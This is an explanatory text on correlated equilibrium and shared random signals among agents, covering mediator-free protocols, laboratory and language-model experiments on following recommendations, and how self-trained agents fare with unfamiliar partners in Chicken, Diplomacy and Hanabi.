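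Suppose a poorly trained central model puts a fraction $m$ of its output between the two valid pairs. Independent policies that copy its marginals then score only $(1-m)^2/2$, which is 0.32 when $m$ is 0.2. A shared signal that selects among $K$ patterns needs $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up, so ten bits are enough for a thousand patterns.

A public bit is enough because both XOR pairs are Nash equilibria of the team's game. The team could also score 1 without a signal if agent 1 always played −1 and agent 2 always played +1. It needs the signal to reproduce the mixture in the data, which matters if the team has to be unpredictable or share out an unpleasant role. The signal carries no observations, so it cannot help when the right pattern depends on something only one agent sees. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a deployment may not allow a public channel.

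### Replacing the mediator with messages

Players who trust no outsider can try to produce private recommendations by talking before they act. Game theorists call this cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. Two players with unlimited computing power cannot produce private recommendations this way, because both know every message they exchange. The conversation therefore works like a public signal, and their payoffs stay within the mixtures of Nash equilibrium payoffs.

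Bárány (1992) proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* that four or more players can supply the shared signal through plain conversation. The players write the equilibrium as a list of joint actions, each repeated in proportion to its probability, like the four seed values for Chicken. Players 1 and 3 share a secret shuffle of the list, and players 2 and 4 share a secret starting position. The shuffle maps the starting position to the entry the group will play, so no single player knows which entry it is. Further secret shuffles then give each player the entry's position in a scrambled copy of the list and a key that turns this position into the player's own action and reveals nothing else.

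After the opening random choices, two players send each message, so the recipient notices at once if one of them lies. The protocol also works for a two-player game if at least two others help with the conversation. The list has to be finite, so the probabilities must be ratios of whole numbers. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) proposes a finite exchange of messages for irrational probabilities, though in practice a team could round them.

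More players are necessary if some may collude or malfunction. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives thresholds for $n$ players when up to $k$ may collude and up to $t$ may behave arbitrarily. Cheap talk can replace the mediator whenever $n>3k+3t$. Four players are therefore enough with one self-interested deviator and no faulty players, as in Bárány's theorem, and seven are enough with one of each. If $n\le k+3t$, cheap talk cannot replace the mediator in general, even with cryptography, so four players are too few with one of each.

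A protocol also has to specify what happens after the players catch a liar. A threat that would hurt those who carry it out may not deter anyone. A Nash equilibrium makes a believable punishment because no player gains by deviating from it alone. *Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) requires every reaction to be the player's best choice at that point. Under this requirement, some pre-play procedure without a mediator can come arbitrarily close to a correlated equilibrium if the equilibrium's probabilities are rational numbers, each player has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs, and each expects more than in their worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets these conditions, since a driver's worst Nash equilibrium pays 2 and the best correlated plan pays 5.25.

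*Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Āzacis, 2024) removes the conditions on payoffs for games with four players. The players run eleven versions of Bárány's protocol at the same time. One is the standard version, six each leave out direct messages between one pair of players, and four each keep one player silent. At the end, they announce keys that reveal any tampering. They act on the standard version if it is clean, and otherwise on a clean version from the six. If all seven show tampering, they work out who lied and use the version in which that player sent nothing. A liar therefore cannot change the distribution of play, and the others do not have to punish anyone.

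### Two players and encryption

Two players can replace the mediator if neither has enough computing power to break the encryption. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, give a protocol that suits short lists like the one for Chicken. Suppose the row driver prepares the list and the column driver chooses from it:

1. The row driver shuffles the four pairs, encrypts each driver's action separately and sends the encrypted list.
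2. The column driver picks one pair at random and re-encrypts the row driver's half of it, so that the row driver cannot recognise which pair it was. The column driver sends this half back.
3. The row driver decrypts it and learns the action to take.
4. The row driver then reveals the column driver's actions in shuffled order, with the random numbers used to encrypt them. The column driver reads the entry for the chosen pair and checks that it matches the encrypted version.

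After each of the first two steps, the sender also proves, without revealing anything else, that they followed the rules. At the end, each driver knows their own action and no more about the other's than a mediator would have revealed.

The row driver learns their action first and could quit before the other driver learns theirs. To deter this, the other driver responds to any detected cheating or early exit by holding the cheater to the lowest payoff they can force, which is 2 in Chicken. Following the recommendation has an expected payoff of 14/3 after "swerve" and 7 after "straight", so the row driver never gains by quitting. Dodis and colleagues prove that, in general, following any recommendation in a correlated equilibrium has an expected payoff at least as high as this punishment. Two players with limited computing power can therefore achieve any correlated equilibrium payoff, up to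 a negligible chance of breaking the code.

In Chicken, the threat is believable because the punisher goes straight and gets 7 if the cheater gives way. In other games, punishing may hurt the punisher as much as the cheater. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) criticises the protocol for this, because its equilibrium concept is too weak for a game with several stages. The paper offers a replacement with a stronger guarantee, but only for a class of correlated equilibria that are mixtures of Nash equilibria. The plan for Chicken with a total payoff of 10.5 is not one of these.

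Dodis and colleagues describe a compromise, found by Lehrer and Sorin, between a full mediator and none. The players send private signals to a mediator, which replies only with public announcements determined by those signals. The mediator therefore needs no private channel back to the players and no randomness of its own.

### When the signal arrives

In a game with several steps, a signal can help or do harm depending on when the players see it. Forges and Ray illustrate this with a two-stage example by Roger Myerson. Player 1 first chooses "out", which ends the game with 3 for each player, or "in". After "in", both players choose at the same time:

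| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players see a fair coin flip between the two stages. They play (top, right) on heads and (bottom, left) on tails. Player 1 expects 4.5 from going in, which is more than 3, so Player 1 goes in and both players average 4.5.

Now suppose that all signals arrive before the game starts. Player 1 gets at most 2 by going in and playing top, and would do better to stay out. No correlated equilibrium of this kind uses that plan, so player 1 always plays bottom after going in. Player 2 then gets at most 2 after "in" and 3 after "out", so player 2's average payoff is at most 3. The coin works only because player 1 has to choose "in" before seeing the result.

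Game theorists have several concepts for signals that arrive during play. Forges and Ray call a device autonomous if it sends signals at every stage but takes no input from the players. A communication device also receives reports from the players, so it can use what they have learned privately. It can support every outcome that an autonomous device can, which in turn can support every outcome that a single signal before play can.

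In extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Forges introduced in 2008, a mediator draws a complete plan for every player at the start but reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the decision it concerns. In Myerson's example, the mediator would tell player 1 to go in, and only then whether to play top or bottom. Forges and Ray note that computer scientists have since found that this concept has remarkable properties for computation and learning. Revealing recommendations gradually also suits a sequential task better than giving them all at the start, because an agent cannot exploit recommendations it has not yet received.

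If agents receive a seed at the start of an episode, as in V-learning, they can compute every draw in advance. An agent that does so is like a player 1 who has already seen the coin. It is safer to release a new random value at each step from a source that no agent can predict.

### How a broken signal shows up

The Chicken plan with a total of 10.5 also shows how each failure appears in a log. In every row of the table except the last, the column driver follows the plan.

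| What happens | Row goes | Column goes | Crashes | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal works | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| The drivers read unrelated seed values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| The row driver has no seed and always goes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.25 | 1.50 |
| The row driver exploits a leaked seed | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.75 | 3.25 |
| Both drivers exploit it | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

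Agents that share a random seed can fall out of step if one restarts, skips a step or loads an older lookup table. Each driver still goes a quarter of the time and the average payoff falls by less than 4%, so you are unlikely to notice the problem from either number. Outcomes that the plan rules out, such as crashes, are a much better sign. With a crash rate of 1/16, fifty simulated crossings produce at least one crash 96% of the time. If one agent is a step behind, comparing its actions with the other's from the step before restores the expected pattern and identifies the cause. Agents can prevent this by deriving each draw from a number that they all observe, such as the time or an episode label, instead of keeping separate counters.

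When one driver lacks the seed, shifting the log by a step does not help, and the forbidden outcomes appear only in encounters with that outsider. In this plan, an outsider who always goes earns exactly as much as a driver who has the seed and obeys it, so it has no incentive to join the scheme. The driver it meets, however, sees its average drop from 5.25 to 1.50. Agents should at least be able to recognise when the other party lacks the signal, and have a policy for that case.

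If only one driver exploits a leaked seed, there are still no crashes, so a safety monitor that counts crashes won't detect the problem. But that driver goes three times as often as it should, and the other's payoff falls. To confirm the cause, a tester can replay the recorded seed values through the table and compare the recommendations with what each agent did. An exploiting driver disobeys on 0 and 1 and obeys on 2 and 3, whereas a driver whose seed is out of sync disobeys after all four values.

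## Whether people and AI agents follow the signal

In a correlated equilibrium, a player has reason to follow a recommendation only if the other players follow theirs. So each player has to know how the device draws its recommendations, expect the others to follow theirs, and care about expected payoff. Forges and Ray point out that a laboratory subject who disobeys may misjudge what their recommendation implies about the other player's recommendation, may not think in expected payoffs, or may doubt that the other player is rational. An experimenter cannot tell from disobedience alone which of these happened.

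### Four devices for one game

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested 192 people, mostly undergraduates, on a game of Chicken with neutral labels for the actions. Each driver gets 7 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 9. Each subject played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, with changing partners. The instructions gave the probabilities used to generate the recommendations and stressed that following them was optional. After each round, the subjects saw both recommendations and both actions.

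Different groups got different devices:

| Device | What it draws | CE? | Payoff if both obey | Followed, all 20 rounds | Followed, last five rounds | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Each crash-free outcome, 1/3 | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 76% | 5.44 |
| Nash | One driver goes, chosen by a fair coin | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 70% | 5.65 |
| Bad | One driver goes, 80%; crash, 20% | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 53% | 5.18 |
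| Very good | Both swerve, 80%; one driver goes, 20% | No | 6.80 | 60% | 51% | 5.35 |

A subject who ignored the device and played the mixed Nash equilibrium would match between 48% and 58% of the recommendations by chance. Subjects clearly exceeded that rate only with the good and Nash devices. The very good device tests whether subjects obey just to please the experimenter. It gives the highest payoff if both drivers obey, but a driver told to swerve would gain 1.44 by going straight if the other obeys. Subjects followed it less as they gained experience, so they were not obeying blindly.

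The device with the 53% figure is a correlated equilibrium, although Forges and Ray's survey describes it as not being one. Its average payoff across the two drivers is lower than that of any Nash equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if these come from a correlated equilibrium and also give higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. A designer therefore can't assume that people will obey a device just because it is a correlated equilibrium.

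The bad device may also have failed because drivers didn't trust each other to follow it. In this game, going straight is the better choice only if the other driver swerves with probability at least 0.6. Under the good and Nash devices, a driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, so obeying is worthwhile if the other obeys at least 60% of the time. Under the bad device, the other driver may also have been told to go straight. If drivers obey both recommendations equally often, following "go straight" is worthwhile only if they obey at least 80% of the time. At the rates that Duffy and Feltovich observed, following it earned about the same as swerving. Because the bad device both gives lower payoffs and requires more trust, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

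Even fairly high obedience produced little benefit. With the good device, both members of a pair obeyed only 53% of the time. Players earned 5.44 on average, compared with 5.39 in rounds without recommendations, and would have earned 6.33 if everyone had obeyed. They also crashed in 14% of rounds, although the device never recommends a crash. Players did somewhat better on both earnings and crashes with the Nash device, which works like a traffic light, but the differences in earnings between the four devices were not statistically significant.

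### What makes people obey more or less

Cason and Sharma (2007) ran a similar test earlier, with a device that gives each player 31.1 points, more than the 28.5 from a fair coin toss between the two pure Nash equilibria. Subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations. They typically followed even more in some further treatments, where they played against a computer program that always obeyed. This is the most direct evidence that doubt about the other player causes some of the disobedience. Duffy and Feltovich, who describe the experiment, find Cason and Sharma's conclusion that players "frequently reject recommendations" too pessimistic.

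Bone and colleagues (2024) chose payoffs that made the two recommendations equally attractive. They used the version of Chicken described earlier, in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 17 and the other gets 11. Both get 14 if both swerve and 2 if they crash. The private device picks each of the three crash-free outcomes a third of the time. If the other driver obeys, obeying either recommendation earns 3 points more on average than disobeying it. Yet Forges and Ray report that subjects followed "swerve" 75% of the time and "go straight" only 65%.

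Although the gains are equal, the risks differ. A driver told to go straight should obey only if the other driver will obey "swerve" at least 75% of the time. Bone and colleagues observed exactly that rate, so such a driver had almost nothing to gain by obeying. A driver told to swerve faces an opponent who is equally likely to have heard either recommendation, and swerving remains the better choice even if that opponent often disobeys. When choosing between devices, it is useful to compute how often the others must obey before each recommendation is worth following, because the CE inequalities assume that everyone else always obeys.

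People also follow a device less when its recommended outcomes are unequal. Anbarci and colleagues (2018) tested this with variants of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. A public device recommended one of the two coordinated outcomes. Subjects followed it less as the gap between the players' payoffs widened, and less when they had less to lose by disobeying. In a related experiment by Bone and colleagues, the pattern of disobedience suggested that some subjects were trying to reach the outcome in which both players yield.

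The form of the signal also matters. In theory, a device that sends meaningless codes can support the same equilibria as one that names actions. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016) compared the two in Battle of the Sexes. According to Forges and Ray, significantly more subjects coordinated when the messages named actions, especially when partners changed from round to round. With codes, players must first agree on what each code means, which is easier with a fixed partner. Policies that read a random seed avoid this problem only if they use the same lookup table.

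### Few people commit to a coarse device

In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), players decide whether to commit to a recommendation before they hear it. *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta, 2020) tested whether people will commit. The game is Moulin and Vial's 3×3 example with the two 7s replaced by 5s. Its only correlated equilibrium is (top, left), which gives each player 3. A device that picks each diagonal cell a third of the time is a CCE and gives each player 3.33 on average.

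Without any device, pairs played (top, left) 90% of the time. When the experimenters used the device only to send recommendations, subjects mostly followed the recommendation to play (top, left) and ignored the other two, as theory predicts. In the treatment that tested the CCE, subjects could either let the computer choose according to the device or choose their own action. Both members of a pair accepted the device in only 31 of 480 cases (6.5%), and neither did in 63.5% of cases. Individual acceptance was about 25% for row players and 19% for column players, and it fell over time.

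About 70% of subjects preferred the same gamble, a lottery over the payoffs 2, 3 and 5, to a sure 3 when the outcome did not depend on another player's choice. Neither keeping the same partner for all 20 rounds nor changing the payoffs made people accept the coarse device.

Georgalos and colleagues consider several explanations. People may dislike letting a random device decide for them, or may dislike the unequal payoffs in two of its three outcomes. The explanation they formally develop is that refusing is the safer equilibrium. If one player commits and the other refuses and plays the Nash action, the computer still draws a random action for the player who committed, who then averages 1.67 instead of 3. If the other player also commits, committing gains only 0.67 over refusing. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the other player commits with probability at least 2/3, far above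 the observed rates.

Another treatment helps separate these explanations. Subjects chose between a sure 3 for both members of a pair and a lottery that paid them (3, 3), (5, 2) or (2, 5), and the computer carried out one member's choice for both. This lottery is as random and unequal as the device, but nobody can lose by trusting a partner who refuses. The contrast with the coarse device remained, which favours the trust explanation, although the treatment had only 24 subjects.

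A device that took effect only if both players accepted it would remove the risk of committing alone. If either refused, both would play the ordinary game and get 3. It is unknown whether people would then accept the device, since the unequal outcomes would remain.

### Play without a device

Players who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching can, in theory, reach the set of correlated equilibria from experience alone. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) studied this in a laboratory experiment with no mediator. Forges and Ray explain that researchers typically use such experiments to test whether the joint pattern of players' actions is consistent with correlated equilibrium, as learning models imply.

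Little correlation may arise within a short period, as Duffy and Feltovich found in rounds without recommendations. They divided these rounds into 64 blocks of five and tested each for correlation between the two players' choices. Six blocks showed correlation at the 10% significance level, about as many as chance would produce. However, play in three of the 16 sessions drifted towards the equilibrium in which the column player goes straight, and in six others it deviated from the mixed equilibrium towards one of the two pure equilibria. Pooling such sessions would produce correlation even if players chose independently in every round, just as averaging over training does in self-play.

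Players can also create their own signal if they can talk. Moreno and Wooders (1998) used a three-player game in which two allies win only if both show the same face of a coin as the third player. If the allies toss independent fair coins, they win a quarter of the time. If they secretly agree on a randomly chosen face, they win half the time. Subjects could send messages to one or both of the other players before choosing, and the allies' choices were highly correlated.

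### Language models and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, behave in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. One of the mechanisms tested was a mediator that acts for any model that delegates to it, like the intermediaries described earlier. Each model proposed a mediator with a public plan, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

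On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.70 with mediation. In a simulation where better-earning models became more common, the average with mediation rose to 1.00. Scores varied widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash above 0.85 and GPT-4o at 0.24. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

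These results don't show that language models trust devices more than people do. A well-designed mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating to it is never worse than defecting oneself, so a player can delegate without trusting the other. Georgalos and colleagues' subjects, by contrast, faced a device that exposed them if they accepted alone. The mediator also doesn't send recommendations. Tewolde and colleagues left out Aumann's kind of device, which does, because it cannot resolve these dilemmas. A player told to cooperate always does better by defecting.

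In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) examine how well an approximate form of correlated equilibrium describes choices that people and models have already made. This form allows each gain from disobeying, $G_i(a_i,b_i)$, to be up to a tolerance that can differ between players and recommendations. Among the joint distributions that satisfy these limits, it selects the most evenly spread one. They fit the tolerances to the observed play and compare the result with quantal response equilibrium, an older model in which players randomise independently and choose better actions more often.

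They applied both models to twelve two-player games with two actions each. The human data came from an earlier experiment, and six OpenAI models supplied 201,600 new decisions. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's prediction and the observed play, where lower is better:

| Who played | Correlated version | Independent version |
|---|---|---|
| Humans against humans | 0.004 | 0.009 |
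| AI against AI | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Humans paired with AI | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Exact obedience fits the human data much worse, with a divergence of 0.085, so allowing some disobedience clearly helps. But the correlated version has four adjustable tolerances in each of these games, while a joint distribution over four outcomes has only three free probabilities, so a close fit to the same data is not strong evidence for that version. With one tolerance for everyone, its divergence on the human data is 0.007, still slightly better than the independent version's.

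The study also provides very little evidence about shared signals. The prompts to the language models contained no public signal or history and did not identify the other player's model. Each decision came from a separate call, so two models' choices should be independent apart from chance. Zhao and colleagues constructed the human–AI pairs by multiplying the action frequencies of people and models who had played separately, which rules out correlation.

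Neither study gave a language model a private recommendation that it was free to ignore. Sampat's neural networks received recommendations, but they were small and trained only for that task. Duffy and Feltovich's four devices would make a good test for language models. Training teaches these models to follow instructions, so a model might obey a recommendation simply because it appears in the prompt. The very good device would reveal this, because a model that maximises its payoff and expects its partner to obey should go straight when told to swerve. Varying how often the partner obeys would show whether the model stops following recommendations when its partner obeys too rarely.

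## What one agent's policy is worth without the signal

An agent that would follow a signal may still have to act where nobody sends one. The CE and CCE conditions provide little information about that case. Each compares a player's payoff from following the correlation device with its payoff from deviating, assuming everyone else follows the device. A gap of zero therefore does not show the policy's payoff with other partners, its worst-case payoff, or whether its actions make sense without the signal.

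In a CCE, a player who follows its recommendations earns at least its security value in expectation, which is the most it can guarantee regardless of what the others do. Otherwise it could gain by deviating to a security strategy, and the CCE conditions rule out such gains. This bound holds only when the player receives its recommendations and the others follow theirs. A player who samples from its marginal policy without the signal can earn much less than its security value.

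### An equilibrium made of bad actions

The online note *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* adapts the following game from one that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, constructed. The game is the same for both players, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs:

| Row player's choice | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 | Column plays 4 |
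|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Action 4** | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Action 1 earns exactly 1 more than action 2, and action 3 earns exactly 1 more than action 4, whatever the other player does. This makes actions 2 and 4 strictly dominated.

Suppose a device picks (2, 2) half the time and (4, 4) half the time. Each player then earns 2. A player who refuses the device and always plays action 1 earns 3 half the time and 0 the other half, or 1.5 on average. Always playing action 3 also earns 1.5 on average, and always playing action 2 or 4 earns 0.5. Refusing lowers a player's average payoff by at least 0.5, so the device's distribution is a CCE, even though no sensible player would use action 2 or 4.

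The gains $G_i(a_i,b_i)$ for the row player show where the CE test fails:

| Row player hears | Plays 1 | Plays 2 | Plays 3 | Plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 | **+1/2** | 0 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Action 4 | −1 | −3/2 | **+1/2** | 0 |
| **Total: refuses the device** | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 |

A player who hears "2" should play 1, and a player who hears "4" should play 3. Doing both gains 1 per round, which is the CE gap.

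A CE never recommends a strictly dominated action. If $b$ is better than $a$ against everything the other players can do, every bracket in $G_i(a,b)$ is positive, so $G_i(a,b)$ is positive whenever the device recommends $a$ with positive probability. If only a mixture of actions beats $a$, the average of the gains $G_i(a,b)$, weighted by that mixture, is positive, so at least one of the gains is positive. In the CCE test, by contrast, the player must use the same replacement after every recommendation. Playing 1 instead of 2 is an improvement, but the player must then also play 1 instead of 4, which loses twice as much as the first switch gains.

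Like Moulin and Vial's scheme, this CCE works only if the players commit before they hear a recommendation.

Mazumdar and colleagues list dominated actions as a drawback of both CE and CCE. Of the two, only a CCE can include strictly dominated actions. A CE can include weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but so can a Nash equilibrium.

Agents trained with a standard algorithm usually would not learn such play. With the payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, action 1's payoff is 0.25 higher than action 2's in every round, so Hedge with a learning rate of 0.2 makes action 2 less than 1% as likely as action 1 after 100 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove more generally that, in two-player games, regret matching and related rules, which choose only among actions with positive regret, stop using strictly dominated actions in the long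 run. If repeatedly deleting such actions leaves one outcome, these rules converge to it. This is true of Moulin and Vial's game, so two agents using these rules would end up at (top, left) with payoffs of 3 each and never find the diagonal device, which has a payoff of 4.

No-regret algorithms can keep playing strictly dominated actions, although MacQueen and Wright state that in general they do so with vanishing probability. For example, suppose a player alternates between actions 2 and 4, and switches permanently to Hedge if its total regret ever exceeds 1. Its average regret vanishes against any opponent, yet two such players alternating in step would play dominated actions forever. A tester who knows only that the CCE gap is zero should therefore check for dominated actions separately. In a payoff table, this takes one comparison for each pair of actions, plus a small linear program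 to find actions dominated by mixtures.

### Taking out one player's policy

To run one agent alone, a team has to extract its marginal policy. In a payoff table this means adding up the probabilities of all joint actions that contain a given action of the player:

$$s_i(a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

In the 4×4 game, each player's marginal policy plays actions 2 and 4 half the time each. If both players draw independently, they play (2, 2) or (4, 4) half the time and earn 2, and they mismatch the other half and earn −1. They average 0.5, down from 2 with the shared signal. The marginal policy earns 0.5 against every opponent, so this is also its worst case.

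A player who mixes actions 1 and 3 equally earns 1.5 whatever the opponent does, which is the game's security value. The extracted policy earns only a third of that, and the opponent's play does not cause the shortfall.

In a two-player game, a player's payoff is the same whether only that player or both players lose the signal, because their choices become independent either way. With three or more players, the payoff can differ because the others may still share a signal.

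In games with several steps, MacQueen and Wright consider only the player's complete plans that could reach a given decision point. They set the probability of an action there to the share of those plans' total weight that belongs to plans choosing it. Suppose an agent's policy consists of two equally likely plans. One turns left at the start, and the other turns right and then accelerates. The left-turning plan also contains an instruction to brake after a right turn, although it never turns right. Averaging the plans separately at each decision point would make the agent brake after half of its right turns, which neither plan ever does. The correct formula excludes the left-turning plan after a right turn, so the agent always accelerates there.

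Even when a policy is extracted correctly, the agent's own incentives don't restrict what it does at some decision points. The agent's own plans could reach these points, but its training partners never led it to them, so its choices there had no effect on its payoff. A new partner can lead it to them immediately.

### Three changes of company

The smallest change is to remove the signal and keep the same partners. MacQueen and Wright give a two-player example in which this destroys an equilibrium. If both players choose $a$, the row player gets 1 and the column player 0. If both choose $b$, the payoffs are reversed. If they differ, each gets −1. A device that picks $(a,a)$ or $(b,b)$ with equal probability gives each player 0.5 on average, and neither gains by disobeying its recommendation, so this is a correlated equilibrium and not merely a coarse one. If the players instead follow their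 marginal policies independently, each gets −0.25 on average. The row player would then do better by always playing $a$, which gives it 0 on average, and the column player by always playing $b$.

The loss from removing the signal grows with the number of patterns the device switches between. If two agents must choose the same one of ten equally good options, and the device picks each equally often, they match only a tenth of the time when they draw independently.

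Agents can also fail when paired with partners from another training run. In the coordination game from earlier, where two players get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, one run of self-play may settle on $a$ and another on $b$. Each result is a Nash equilibrium with the highest possible payoff, and neither uses a signal. But a row player from one run paired with a column player from the other gets 0 every time, because they have learned different arbitrary conventions. A run that alternated between $a$ and $b$ would have left its agents with a fifty-fifty marginal policy, which earns 1/2 on average with a partner from either run. That policy is safer with unfamiliar partners, even though it looked worse in training.

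Opponents may also want to hurt the agent, and there may be several of them. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) analyses a three-player coin game. Player 3 takes a penny from each of the other two unless all three coins match, in which case player 3 pays each of them a penny. If all three toss fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium and player 3 earns 1 penny on average. If the other two agree to show heads while player 3 keeps tossing, all three coins match half the time and player 3's average falls to 0. Nash equilibrium, like CE and CCE, rules out only profitable deviations by one player at a time.

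### Measuring the loss

MacQueen and Wright define the vulnerability of a strategy profile $s$ for player $i$ as

$$\text{Vul}_i(s,X)=\max_{x\in X}\bigl[u_i(s)-u_i(s_i,x)\bigr],$$

where $X$ is a set of strategy combinations that the other players might use. It measures how far player $i$'s payoff can fall if player $i$ keeps the same strategy and the others switch to the worst combination in that set. The choice of set encodes what the tester expects. If it contains every strategy, the formula gives the loss against opponents who want to hurt the agent. If it contains only strategies that other training runs could produce, it gives the loss from mismatched conventions.

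MacQueen and Wright assume that the opponents cannot correlate their strategies. If player $i$'s policy is fixed, this assumption does not change the worst case, because some single combination of the opponents' actions is always at least as bad for player $i$ as any mixture. Coordination does affect whether the opponents find that combination. In Moreno and Wooders's game, two opponents who each adapt alone have no reason to leave the equilibrium, but they do if they can talk to each other. Randomising together becomes useful to them once player 3 can adapt, since player 3 can then easily beat opponents who always show heads. If they secretly toss one shared coin, player 3 gets 0 whatever it does.

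When $s$ is a profile of marginal policies, the baseline $u_i(s)$ is already the payoff without the signal, so vulnerability doesn't include the loss from removing it. The 4×4 game has a vulnerability of zero because the marginal policy earns 0.5 with its old partner and with everyone else. The table shows the row player's payoffs in five games. In the coordination game, the device picks $(a,a)$ or $(b,b)$ equally often. The last column allows the opponent any strategy.

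| Game and device | On the device | Marginals, independent | Marginal, worst case | Security value | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, traffic light | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Moulin and Vial's diagonal | 4 | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| The 4×4 game | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MacQueen and Wright's game | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Coordination game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

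The drop in payoff from play with the device to the worst case is the loss from removing the signal plus the vulnerability, and a report on an agent should give both. In four of the five games, the marginal policy's worst case is also below the security value, so an untrained player could have guaranteed more.

### What happened when trained agents met strangers

The best-known early case is DORA, an agent for the board game Diplomacy trained entirely by self-play in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and have to form temporary alliances. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they cooperate only through their moves. An order to support another player's attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, which leaves a lot of room for arbitrary conventions.

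The researchers put one agent among six copies of another. Equal skill would give the lone agent a score of about 14.3%.

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet, an older imitator of human play | 22.8% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |

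DORA easily beat a lone SearchBot but scored below par among six of them. It did beat the weaker DipNet, so skill still mattered. The last two rows are the most relevant here, because their agents differ only in training run, yet each does badly among copies of the other. A version that started from human games and then trained by self-play scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs.

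DORA's copies randomised independently on each turn, with no shared signal, so the missing signal cannot explain these scores. The scores are evidence about mismatched conventions, though they may also partly reflect being outnumbered, since six copies that cooperate smoothly act a little like a coalition against the seventh player.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in games with cooperation, even unlimited self-play doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people. For example, an agent that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The researchers trained their agent to stay close to human play, and it did very well in a tournament with people.

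Those results are several years old and come from outdated agents, but plain self-play still has the problem in recent tests. The card game Hanabi is a common test because players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints, whose meaning depends on convention. In a small version by MacQueen and Wright, one player sees which of two hands was randomly dealt and sends one of two signals, and two other players must both guess the hand. Across 30 runs of self-play from different random starting points, some runs used the first signal for one hand and some for the other. The vulnerability against partners from other runs was about 1, the whole payoff.

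In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues tested agents on the full two-player game, where a perfect score is 25 (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, 2026). They paired each agent with its own training partner, partners from other runs of the same method, bots trained on many human games, and a community-built bot that follows written human conventions.

| Method | Own partner | Other runs | Bots from human games | Convention-following bot |
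|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with strong pressure to randomise | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

Off-belief learning restricts how an agent may interpret its partner's past moves. A language model wrote and refined the program in the last row, with no conventions supplied and access only to games between copies of that program.

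The scores in the first column predict the others very poorly. The method that scores lowest with its own partner does best by far with the convention-following bot. Adding pressure to randomise removes nearly all the mismatch between runs, but the resulting agents do slightly worse than plain self-play agents when paired with the bots that learned from people. Agents from all these runs can agree with one another and still have settled on behaviour that nobody else uses.

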